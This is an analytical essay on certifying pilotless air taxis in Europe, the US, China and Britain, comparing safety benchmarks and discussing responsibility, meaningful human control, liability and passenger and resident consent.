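Europe has no final rules for certifying an AI system that flies passengers without a pilot. On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and eventually to cover more parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the specifications as a proposal and did not list the second proposal among its recent work.

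The June 2026 concept paper on advanced automation is also still a draft, and EASA took comments on it until August 12. Certification has traditionally been based only on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the draft, a system that clearly makes flying safer overall could qualify for slightly less demanding assurance. This would not apply to catastrophic failure conditions, so it would probably not ease the requirements much for the software that keeps an air taxi in the air.

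The first European approvals of learned systems will be much more modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them to start with warnings that an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, and then cover systems that detect other traffic.

The US rules for powered-lift aircraft are final, but the FAA wrote them for aircraft with pilots. A 2024 rule covers pilot training and operations. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* notes that guidance on certifying the designs followed in 2025. Wisk therefore has to agree with the FAA on how to show that its air taxi is safe without a pilot.

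The drone rule, Part 108, would not settle this for Wisk. It would generally keep drones below 400 feet and require approval for the area where they fly. According to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025), operators with larger aircraft or fleets would need a certificate, a training programme and extra safety procedures. The White House has been reviewing the final version since July 10, 2026, and its contents were not yet public when Harrison (2026) wrote *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Ryan reported that the FAA had already missed the deadline for proposing the rule by nearly a year.

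China has already certified a pilotless passenger aircraft, EHang's EH216-S. It received its type certificate in October 2023 and its production certificate in April 2024, according to eVTOL News' *EHang EH216-S (production model)*. In March 2025, two operators, one in Guangzhou and one in Hefei, received certificates to fly passengers in it. The Hefei certificate was issued under China's safety rules for civil unmanned aircraft (CCAR-92), according to businessaviation.aero's *Ehang receives Air Operator Certificates for its EH216-S*.

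EHang's certificates are final, but selling tickets to the public needs another approval, which the Hefei service was still waiting for in August 2026. FLYING wrote that customers in both cities could buy tickets, as did Monika in *EHang secures China's first Air Operator Certificate*, but both reports were premature.

EHang now offers to use its Chinese certificates and experience to help other countries approve the aircraft in months instead of years. 吴 reports that Sri Lanka was the first to join the scheme. A foreign regulator can reasonably reuse evidence about the motors and batteries, but it would need new evidence about anything that depends on local weather, radio interference or other air traffic.

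### Equivalent to what?

Regulators often require a new way of flying to be as safe as the one it replaces, but an air taxi could replace several things. The table compares them for a ten-minute flight of 20 miles, using rough American figures for cars and helicopters. Airliners appear twice because their flights last about two hours on average, so the risk per hour is half the risk per flight. The last two columns are for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, which would make 12 million such flights a year.

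| Standard | Approximate risk | Risk on one air taxi flight | Fatal accidents a year | Time for a clean record to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 1 fatal accident in 150,000 hours | 1 in 900,000 | 13 | 12 weeks |
| Car | 1 death in 100 million miles | 1 in 5 million | 2.4 | 15 months |
| Airliner, per flight | 1 fatal accident in 5 million flights | 1 in 5 million | 2.4 | 15 months |
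| Airliner, per hour | 1 fatal accident in 10 million hours | 1 in 60 million | 0.2 | 15 years |

Helicopters are the closest match to air taxis because they carry small groups over cities and land on roofs, and regulators already allow operators to sell seats on them. If a pilotless air taxi were twice as safe as a helicopter, banning it could keep some passengers in the more dangerous aircraft. But helicopter flights are relatively rare. A large air taxi fleet with helicopters' accident rate would have a fatal crash every month, and the public would probably not accept that for long.

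The argument for comparing air taxis with cars is that most passengers would otherwise have gone by road, so a flight that is safer than the drive saves lives. However, the comparison makes air taxis look safer than they are, because the car figure counts individual deaths and an air taxi crash could kill everyone on board. Some passengers would also have stayed at home without air taxis, and people living under the route would face a risk that the drive did not pose to them.

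Most people associate buying a ticket to fly with the safety standard of airliners. Passengers can't judge an aircraft's software and have to rely on the regulator. It is hard to choose between the two airliner rows, which differ by a factor of 12. Risk per flight seems the fairer measure, because much of the danger in flying comes during take-off and landing, and an air taxi does both every ten minutes. Matching the airliners' risk per flight would be a demanding but reasonable long-term target. Requiring proof of that before the first paying passenger would rule out piloted air taxis too.

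None of these comparisons shows whether removing the pilot is a good idea. A pilotless eVTOL could be safer than a helicopter because it has eight motors, but it could be safer still with a pilot. Answering that question requires comparing the same aircraft with and without a pilot on board, just as EASA's reduced-crew study compared one pilot with two in the same kind of airliner.

Accident records would take far too long to show whether an aircraft is safe without a pilot. Suppose the piloted version has one fatal accident per million flight hours and the pilotless version has half as many. With 1,000 aircraft of each kind, researchers would need about 25 years, and more than 70 fatal accidents, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

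Simulator tests could provide some evidence much sooner. Independent engineers could devise 300 emergencies that the developers had never seen, and run each one with pilots and with the software. If the software handled all 300 safely, it would probably fail in fewer than one in 100 emergencies of that kind, the rate that Xue and colleagues assumed for an eVTOL pilot. The pilots' results would show whether they fail more often than that. The test would cover only emergencies that the engineers thought of, so it would work best if they included people who have dealt with real ones.

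## Responsibility for accidents and passengers' consent

Some people would want a person in control of an air taxi even if tests proved that the software flew better. Their argument concerns responsibility:

1. Someone must answer for what happens on a flight.
2. Only a person can do that.
3. It is fair to make a person answer only for what they control.
4. Therefore, a person must keep control of the flight.

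The argument is appealing because a computer can't apologise to a bereaved family, compensate them or go to prison. But "control" could mean control over the software or the company's procedures, which an engineer or manager can have without any influence over a flight in progress. The argument supports human control of the flight itself only if nobody without that control could properly answer for the flight.

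### The pilot in command in law

ICAO's rules of the air give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and make them responsible for operating it within the rules, "whether manipulating the controls or not". American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. A captain is therefore responsible even while the autopilot or a colleague is flying.

In an emergency, the pilot in command may also break the rules as far as safety requires. The European Cockpit Association sees this power as part of what makes pilots the final decision-makers on safety. It may be the hardest part of the job to give to software, because engineers can only program exceptions they think of in advance, such as entering closed airspace after a motor failure.

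Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, an international treaty signed in 1944, forbids pilotless aircraft to fly over another country without its special permission. It also requires each country to ensure that pilotless flights are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". ICAO applies the article to both remotely piloted and fully autonomous aircraft. The article doesn't specify that a person has to exercise this control during the flight, and it protects other aircraft rather than the pilotless aircraft's own passengers. Each country remains free to allow pilotless flights within its own borders, as China has done.

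ICAO has since written standards for remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders. ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* describes rules, due to apply from November 26, 2026, that require operators to hold a special certificate and designate a remote pilot to be in command. According to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO "agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration"* (2026), standards for remote pilots' licences and airworthiness were in place by March, but ICAO was still finalising those for detect and avoid and for fitting in with air traffic control. These standards are written for aircraft that have a remote pilot, so they offer little guidance on one that nobody can command.

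Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk AI must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is going wrong, override it and stop it. Most of these duties don't apply directly to aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation safety rules for AI. This is one reason for EASA's unfinished proposals. The Act also lets the form of oversight vary with the risks and the system's autonomy, so it doesn't settle whether a supervisor must be able to stop every landing.

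### Who commands a self-flying aircraft

In most current plans, the supervisor is the pilot in command. Under Boeing's, the supervisor takes on that role by accepting the flight plan. Under EU law, a person who monitors an automatic flight is its remote pilot if they can intervene and change its course at any time. A supervisor who can divert an air taxi probably qualifies while the radio link works. If the link fails, nobody fits the definition until it is restored, even if passengers are on board.

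The United Kingdom has studied this problem in unusual detail. The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published its final report on autonomous flight in May 2026. Its main recommendations, listed on its *Aviation autonomy* page, include reallocating the pilot's responsibilities on fully autonomous flights. During the consultation, the Law Gazette called the pilot in command's central place in the law a fundamental problem and mentioned a new legal role as one solution. The government must now decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

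The New Law Journal's *Law Commission launches recommendations on drones* (2026) reports that no specific British law stops one pilot from controlling several aircraft, which creates legal uncertainty. The Law Commission decided against a fixed maximum number of aircraft per pilot, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*. That is sensible, because the number a person can manage depends on the aircraft and the task. But supervisors then have no legal limit to cite if their employer assigns them more aircraft than they can manage.

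Some of a captain's powers are hard to use from the ground. A captain can order the crew to restrain a violent passenger, whereas a supervisor can only talk to the people on board and land the aircraft early. The law firm Weightmans listed responsibility for passengers' behaviour as one of the uncertain points in the Commission's earlier proposals.

### What it means to answer for an accident

People can answer for an accident in several ways, which require different kinds of control:

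| What answering involves | Who could do it | What they need to control |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating victims | Operator, manufacturer or insurer | Nothing |
| Explaining the accident | Investigators and engineers | Nothing, but they need good records |
| Preventing another one | Manufacturer, operator or regulator | The design or the procedures |
| Accepting blame or punishment | Whoever made a culpable decision | That decision |

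Someone should always compensate the victims, explain what happened and try to prevent a repeat. It is less clear that someone should always take the blame, since some accidents are nobody's fault. ICAO's standards separate accident investigation from efforts to assign blame, partly because witnesses speak more freely if they don't expect punishment.

Unlike a computer, a company can answer for an accident. It is a person in law, and it can pay compensation, change its procedures and be prosecuted. It can't feel guilty or go to prison, and a bereaved family may want an individual to face them, but that individual could be the chief executive.

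The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". If engineers can't predict what a machine will do, they don't control it well enough to deserve blame for its actions, and neither does the person using it. This is a good reason not to blame an engineer for failing to foresee a particular mistake. But the company can be held responsible for choosing to put passengers in a machine it knew would make some mistakes.

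It is unfair to blame someone for something they couldn't control, but they may still owe compensation. An employer, for example, usually has to pay for harm that an employee causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A captain's responsibility falls between blame and compensation. The captain remains responsible for the flight while asleep in the crew bunk, and most pilots would consider that fair. The captain accepted the job, knows what the other pilots can do, decides when it is safe to leave the cockpit, and can expect them to call if something goes wrong. Under similar conditions, a supervisor could be responsible for an aircraft they aren't watching, but only if they understand the software about as well as a captain understands a first officer.

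### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what happens when those terms aren't met. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the public reaction to Air France Flight 447.

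A later road accident shows how this can happen to a supervisor. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

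Investigators found that Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from monitoring a self-driving car. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Uber's decisions left the car dependent on a single bored person, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

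### Meaningful human control

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for judging whether people really control an automated system, which they called tracking and tracing. Diplomats and campaigners were arguing about autonomous weapons at the time, but the two philosophers intended the conditions to apply to other machines too.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If people want an air taxi to land only where it won't hurt anyone, it should abandon the landing when somebody walks onto the pad. The aircraft can meet this condition without anyone pressing a button.

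Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others can justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. Naming someone on a form doesn't meet this condition if they lack that understanding.

To see how these ideas apply to a supervisor of three air taxis, suppose that a passenger in one aircraft collapses. The supervisor starts arranging a landing near a hospital. Meanwhile, the second aircraft is flying through cold rain, which drains its battery faster than its software expects. It raises the alarm 60 seconds before its last alternative landing site goes out of range. The supervisor needs another 40 seconds to finish with the sick passenger, then 30 seconds to understand the battery problem and order a diversion:

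40 + 30 = 70 seconds

The order comes ten seconds too late, and the second aircraft crashes. A supervisor looking after only that aircraft would have had 30 seconds to spare.

The supervisor was legally in command, and the records show that the alarm was on the screen for a minute before the landing site went out of range. A newspaper could truthfully report that the supervisor didn't respond in that minute. Elish warned about this position. The supervisor had the authority and the means to divert the aircraft, but someone else had decided how many aircraft they would watch and how early the alarm would sound.

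The aircraft also failed the tracking condition. Everyone wanted it to keep enough power to land, but it carried on towards a site it could no longer reach. If it had measured the battery's charge correctly and diverted by itself, it would have met the condition even while the supervisor was busy with the sick passenger.

Tracing responsibility to someone depends on what each person knew. Nobody had told the supervisor about the software's weakness in cold rain. A battery engineer knew that the tests hadn't included such weather, but assumed that the company wouldn't fly in it. An operations manager had seen simulations in which two simultaneous problems took 70 seconds to handle, but approved three aircraft per supervisor. If the manager also knew about the gap in the tests, responsibility traces to them. If each person knew only part of the problem, nobody meets the tracing condition, and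 the company had lost meaningful control before the aircraft took off.

The company could fix this by giving one person the job of knowing all the important limits and the power to ground the fleet. That person would be in control in a real sense, but could be off duty and unable to intervene during any particular flight. Meaningful human control is therefore a reason to have people who understand the system and answer for it, but not proof that one of them must be able to intervene in every flight.

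Pilots could reasonably object that this sets the standard too low, because there might be nobody who can help when the aircraft meets a situation its designers didn't foresee. But that objection is about safety, and it depends on whether the person would rescue more flights than they endangered. Another difficulty is that people's reasons conflict. The company may want to keep to the schedule, the passenger may want to arrive, and residents may want the aircraft to go elsewhere. An aircraft can't track everyone's reasons at once, so someone has to decide whose reasons matter most.

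### Liability without a nominal pilot

Developers can reply that if a lift's cable snaps, the building's owner and the manufacturer are responsible, and nobody expects the lift to have a driver who takes the blame. Airlines are already responsible to passengers in much the same way. Stovold and Wilson (2026), in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, explain that the main treaty on international flights makes the carrier liable, whatever technology it uses to fly. If a passenger is killed or injured in an accident, the carrier can't avoid liability for the first 151,880 special drawing rights of proven damages (a little over $200,000) by showing that it did nothing wrong. Most air taxi flights will be domestic, so the treaty won't cover them directly, but EU law applies the same rules to European airlines' domestic flights.

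A nominal pilot can make this system work worse. Suppose a fault will cause one crash costing $40 million, and the manufacturer could correct it for $10 million. If the manufacturer must pay for the crash, it saves $30 million by correcting the fault. But if a court decides that the nominal pilot was 80% to blame, the operator that employs the pilot pays $32 million and the manufacturer only $8 million. The manufacturer would then save $2 million by leaving the fault alone. The operator would want it corrected, but may not know that it exists. This problem mostly disappears if one company both builds and operates the aircraft.

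Manufacturers sometimes accept responsibility. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash, and agreed not to blame the pilots. That year, US prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the aircraft, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Even if there is no pilot, blame may still fall on a manufacturer's junior employees rather than on the people who made the important decisions.

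The liability rules also have gaps. Above the treaty's first limit, a carrier can avoid paying more if it proves that it and its staff were not negligent. That may be easier if there was no pilot whose actions a family could question. The family might then have to sue a software supplier and prove that its product was defective, which could require access to the code and expensive experts. A new EU directive should help, since it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) acknowledges that more may need to be done about product liability for aircraft that rely on AI.

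International reform is further away. In 2025 Kazakhstan asked ICAO to study a common system of liability for autonomous flights. ICAO did not add the proposal to its legal programme, and Stovold and Wilson see no sign that ICAO will return to it before its next ordinary assembly in 2028. They expect the first lawsuits to be mainly about how to divide responsibility among carriers, manufacturers and software developers.

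Compensation can't replace criminal law, but lawmakers can stop criminal responsibility from falling automatically on the person nearest the controls. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, when an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company behind the system will have to answer to the regulator. A similar law for aircraft could protect supervisors from blame for what the software does, while leaving them responsible for their own conduct, such as coming to work drunk.

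### The pilots' rejoinder

Pilots' associations agree that it is wrong to blame people for things they can't control. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) complains that pilots sometimes take the blame for failures in the wider system, and warns that this can make them less decisive. But the associations want to solve this by giving whoever is accountable enough control to match. ECA and IFALPA also want investigators to be able to reconstruct what a display showed at any moment. In the imagined crash, that record would protect the supervisor only if it also showed what was happening to the other two aircraft.

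The associations' best answer to the liability argument is that compensation comes only after an accident, while a captain can refuse to take off or abandon a landing before anyone gets hurt. A company that expects to pay for accidents may decide that an occasional payment costs less than cancelling flights. An independent professional has strong reasons to decide differently, because they could lose their licence and, on a piloted aircraft, their life.

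This is a good reason to give someone independent the power to stop a flight. Before take-off, that person could be a supervisor or a maintenance engineer, provided the law protects them from dismissal for using this power. A person can abandon a landing only if they can intervene during the flight. But if software does this more reliably, requiring a person to do it would make passengers less safe so that someone could be held responsible, and few passengers would accept this if they understood it.

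The responsibility argument therefore leaves two acceptable arrangements. Either the supervisor has the information, time, competence, means and authority to control what they answer for, or the company answers for it instead. The argument does not support giving a supervisor full responsibility but little control, though this may be the cheapest arrangement for the company.

### Whether people would get on board

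Public surveys give very different answers depending on the question. In 2017 the bank UBS asked 8,000 people about pilotless planes. *Pilotless planes no thanks say more than half of travelers* (Fox News) reports that 54% would probably refuse to board one, even for a lower fare, and 17% were willing. Americans were the most willing, at 27%, and the French and Germans the least, at 13%. Two years later, the software company Ansys asked more than 22,000 people whether they would fly in an autonomous aircraft in their lifetimes. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports that about 70% said yes, and 58% would do so within ten years.

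Public opinion might have changed between the two surveys, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. People asked about their whole lives can imagine an aircraft that has flown safely for decades.

*Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a survey from Kingston University London, found a similar difference among the same people. Only 23% of the 312 passengers surveyed were willing to fly without a pilot, but if pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones, 47% would be likely to fly in one and another 31% highly likely. The researchers recruited people online and through social media, and 93% were between 18 and 34, so these percentages don't represent passengers in general. Still, the contrast suggests that many people who refuse now would accept pilotless flight given evidence that it is safer.

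The same researchers questioned 15 pilots. Fourteen agreed that automation improves safety, but 12 opposed removing pilots entirely. Pilots have knowledge that passengers lack, but they also have a financial interest in the answer, and 15 is too few to represent the profession.

Larger British surveys have asked about air taxis without specifying that they would be pilotless. In April 2026, 40% of 1,220 adults said they would be willing to use flying taxis, according to *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity* (2026) by NATS, Britain's main provider of air traffic control. The University of Birmingham's *Rethinking the Skies* (2026) describes a survey of 3,588 adults from the winter of 2024–25, in which only 28% said they would be comfortable being among the first passengers on an eVTOL, compared with 64% once services had run for five years. Waiting for others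 to go first is reasonable for each person, but somebody has to fly during those five years, and even a good record by then would be weak evidence about very rare accidents.

Human oversight seems to matter a lot to people. In NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* (2025), half of 1,217 adults supported using AI to manage air traffic and routes. In the 2026 survey, 76% were uncomfortable with AI managing air traffic control without human oversight. The questions differ too much to compare the results strictly, but people may well accept AI in a job and still want someone watching it. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a member of staff on board. An air taxi company could similarly reassure passengers with an attendant who can't fly, although the attendant would take up a seat and wouldn't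 help prevent a crash.

People who work in aviation are also undecided about AI. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey that asked 231 of them about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average rating for comfort, trust and acceptance was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint. Their acceptance of a system that could take over from the pilot and abandon a landing averaged 4.27. They were least comfortable, at 3.62, with a system that replaced air traffic controllers, who would then lose their skills.

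Two-thirds of the professionals rejected at least one of the eight uses. This sounds like strong opposition, but someone with a 13% chance of rejecting each use would reject at least one about two-thirds of the time:

1 − 0.87⁸ = 0.67

Real answers aren't independent in this way, but the calculation shows that the two-thirds figure is compatible with fairly broad acceptance of each use. The survey closed in January 2024, and more than three-quarters of the respondents worked directly with AI, so it may not reflect what most pilots and controllers think now. None of the eight uses was a pilotless passenger aircraft. EASA plans a second survey, of the general public.

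### What consent can justify

Surveys measure what people would accept, but passengers' fear or confidence is a poor guide to how often an air taxi will fail. A regulator shouldn't approve a dangerous aircraft or ban a safe one because of how many people say they would board it.

Passengers' attitudes can still justify some rules. If many passengers care whether there is a pilot on board, the company should tell them before they pay, and explain what the supervisor on the ground can and can't do. Calling the supervisor a "pilot" in an advertisement could mislead people into boarding. Attitudes are also a good reason to introduce pilotless flights gradually and to keep other ways of travelling available. Someone who needs an air ambulance, or whose island has lost its ferry, has much less choice than a tourist.

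American law on private spaceflight relies heavily on passengers' consent. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and Congress has largely prevented the FAA from regulating the passengers' safety. A few adventurous people can accept an unusual risk in this way, but it would be a poor model for air taxis, which are supposed to become ordinary transport for people who have no time to study the risks, and for their children. Even for spaceflight, the FAA regulates the danger to people on the ground, because passengers can't consent on their behalf.

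People under an air taxi route are in the same position. In the Birmingham survey, 75% of respondents were concerned about eVTOLs crashing into the ground or buildings. The University of Birmingham researchers also held sessions with 27 people who lived within 20 miles of Bicester, chosen because they were near an eVTOL landing site there. Some feared that communities would bear the burdens of the flights and see few of the benefits.

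Suppose a fleet of air taxis matched airliners' risk per flight and therefore had 2.4 fatal accidents a year. If one in ten of those accidents killed one person on the ground, there would be 0.24 such deaths a year. If 500,000 people lived under the routes, each would have about a one in two million chance of being killed this way each year. Most people would consider that risk very small, but residents would bear it whether or not they flew.

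No company could get the consent of all 500,000 people, and requiring it would let any one of them stop the service. Society accepts similar risks from lorries and airliners partly because nearly everyone benefits from them. That justification is weaker for an expensive service that few residents use. Residents should therefore have a say in where the routes go, through local consultation and elected representatives, and shouldn't have to prove negligence to get compensation. In most cases, British law already makes an aircraft's owner liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence.

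Residents' interests may also conflict with passengers' preferences. If removing the pilot halved the number of crashes, it would halve the danger to people on the ground, even if most passengers felt safer with a pilot. Passengers' willingness to fly without a pilot would not justify the added danger to residents if the number of crashes doubled.
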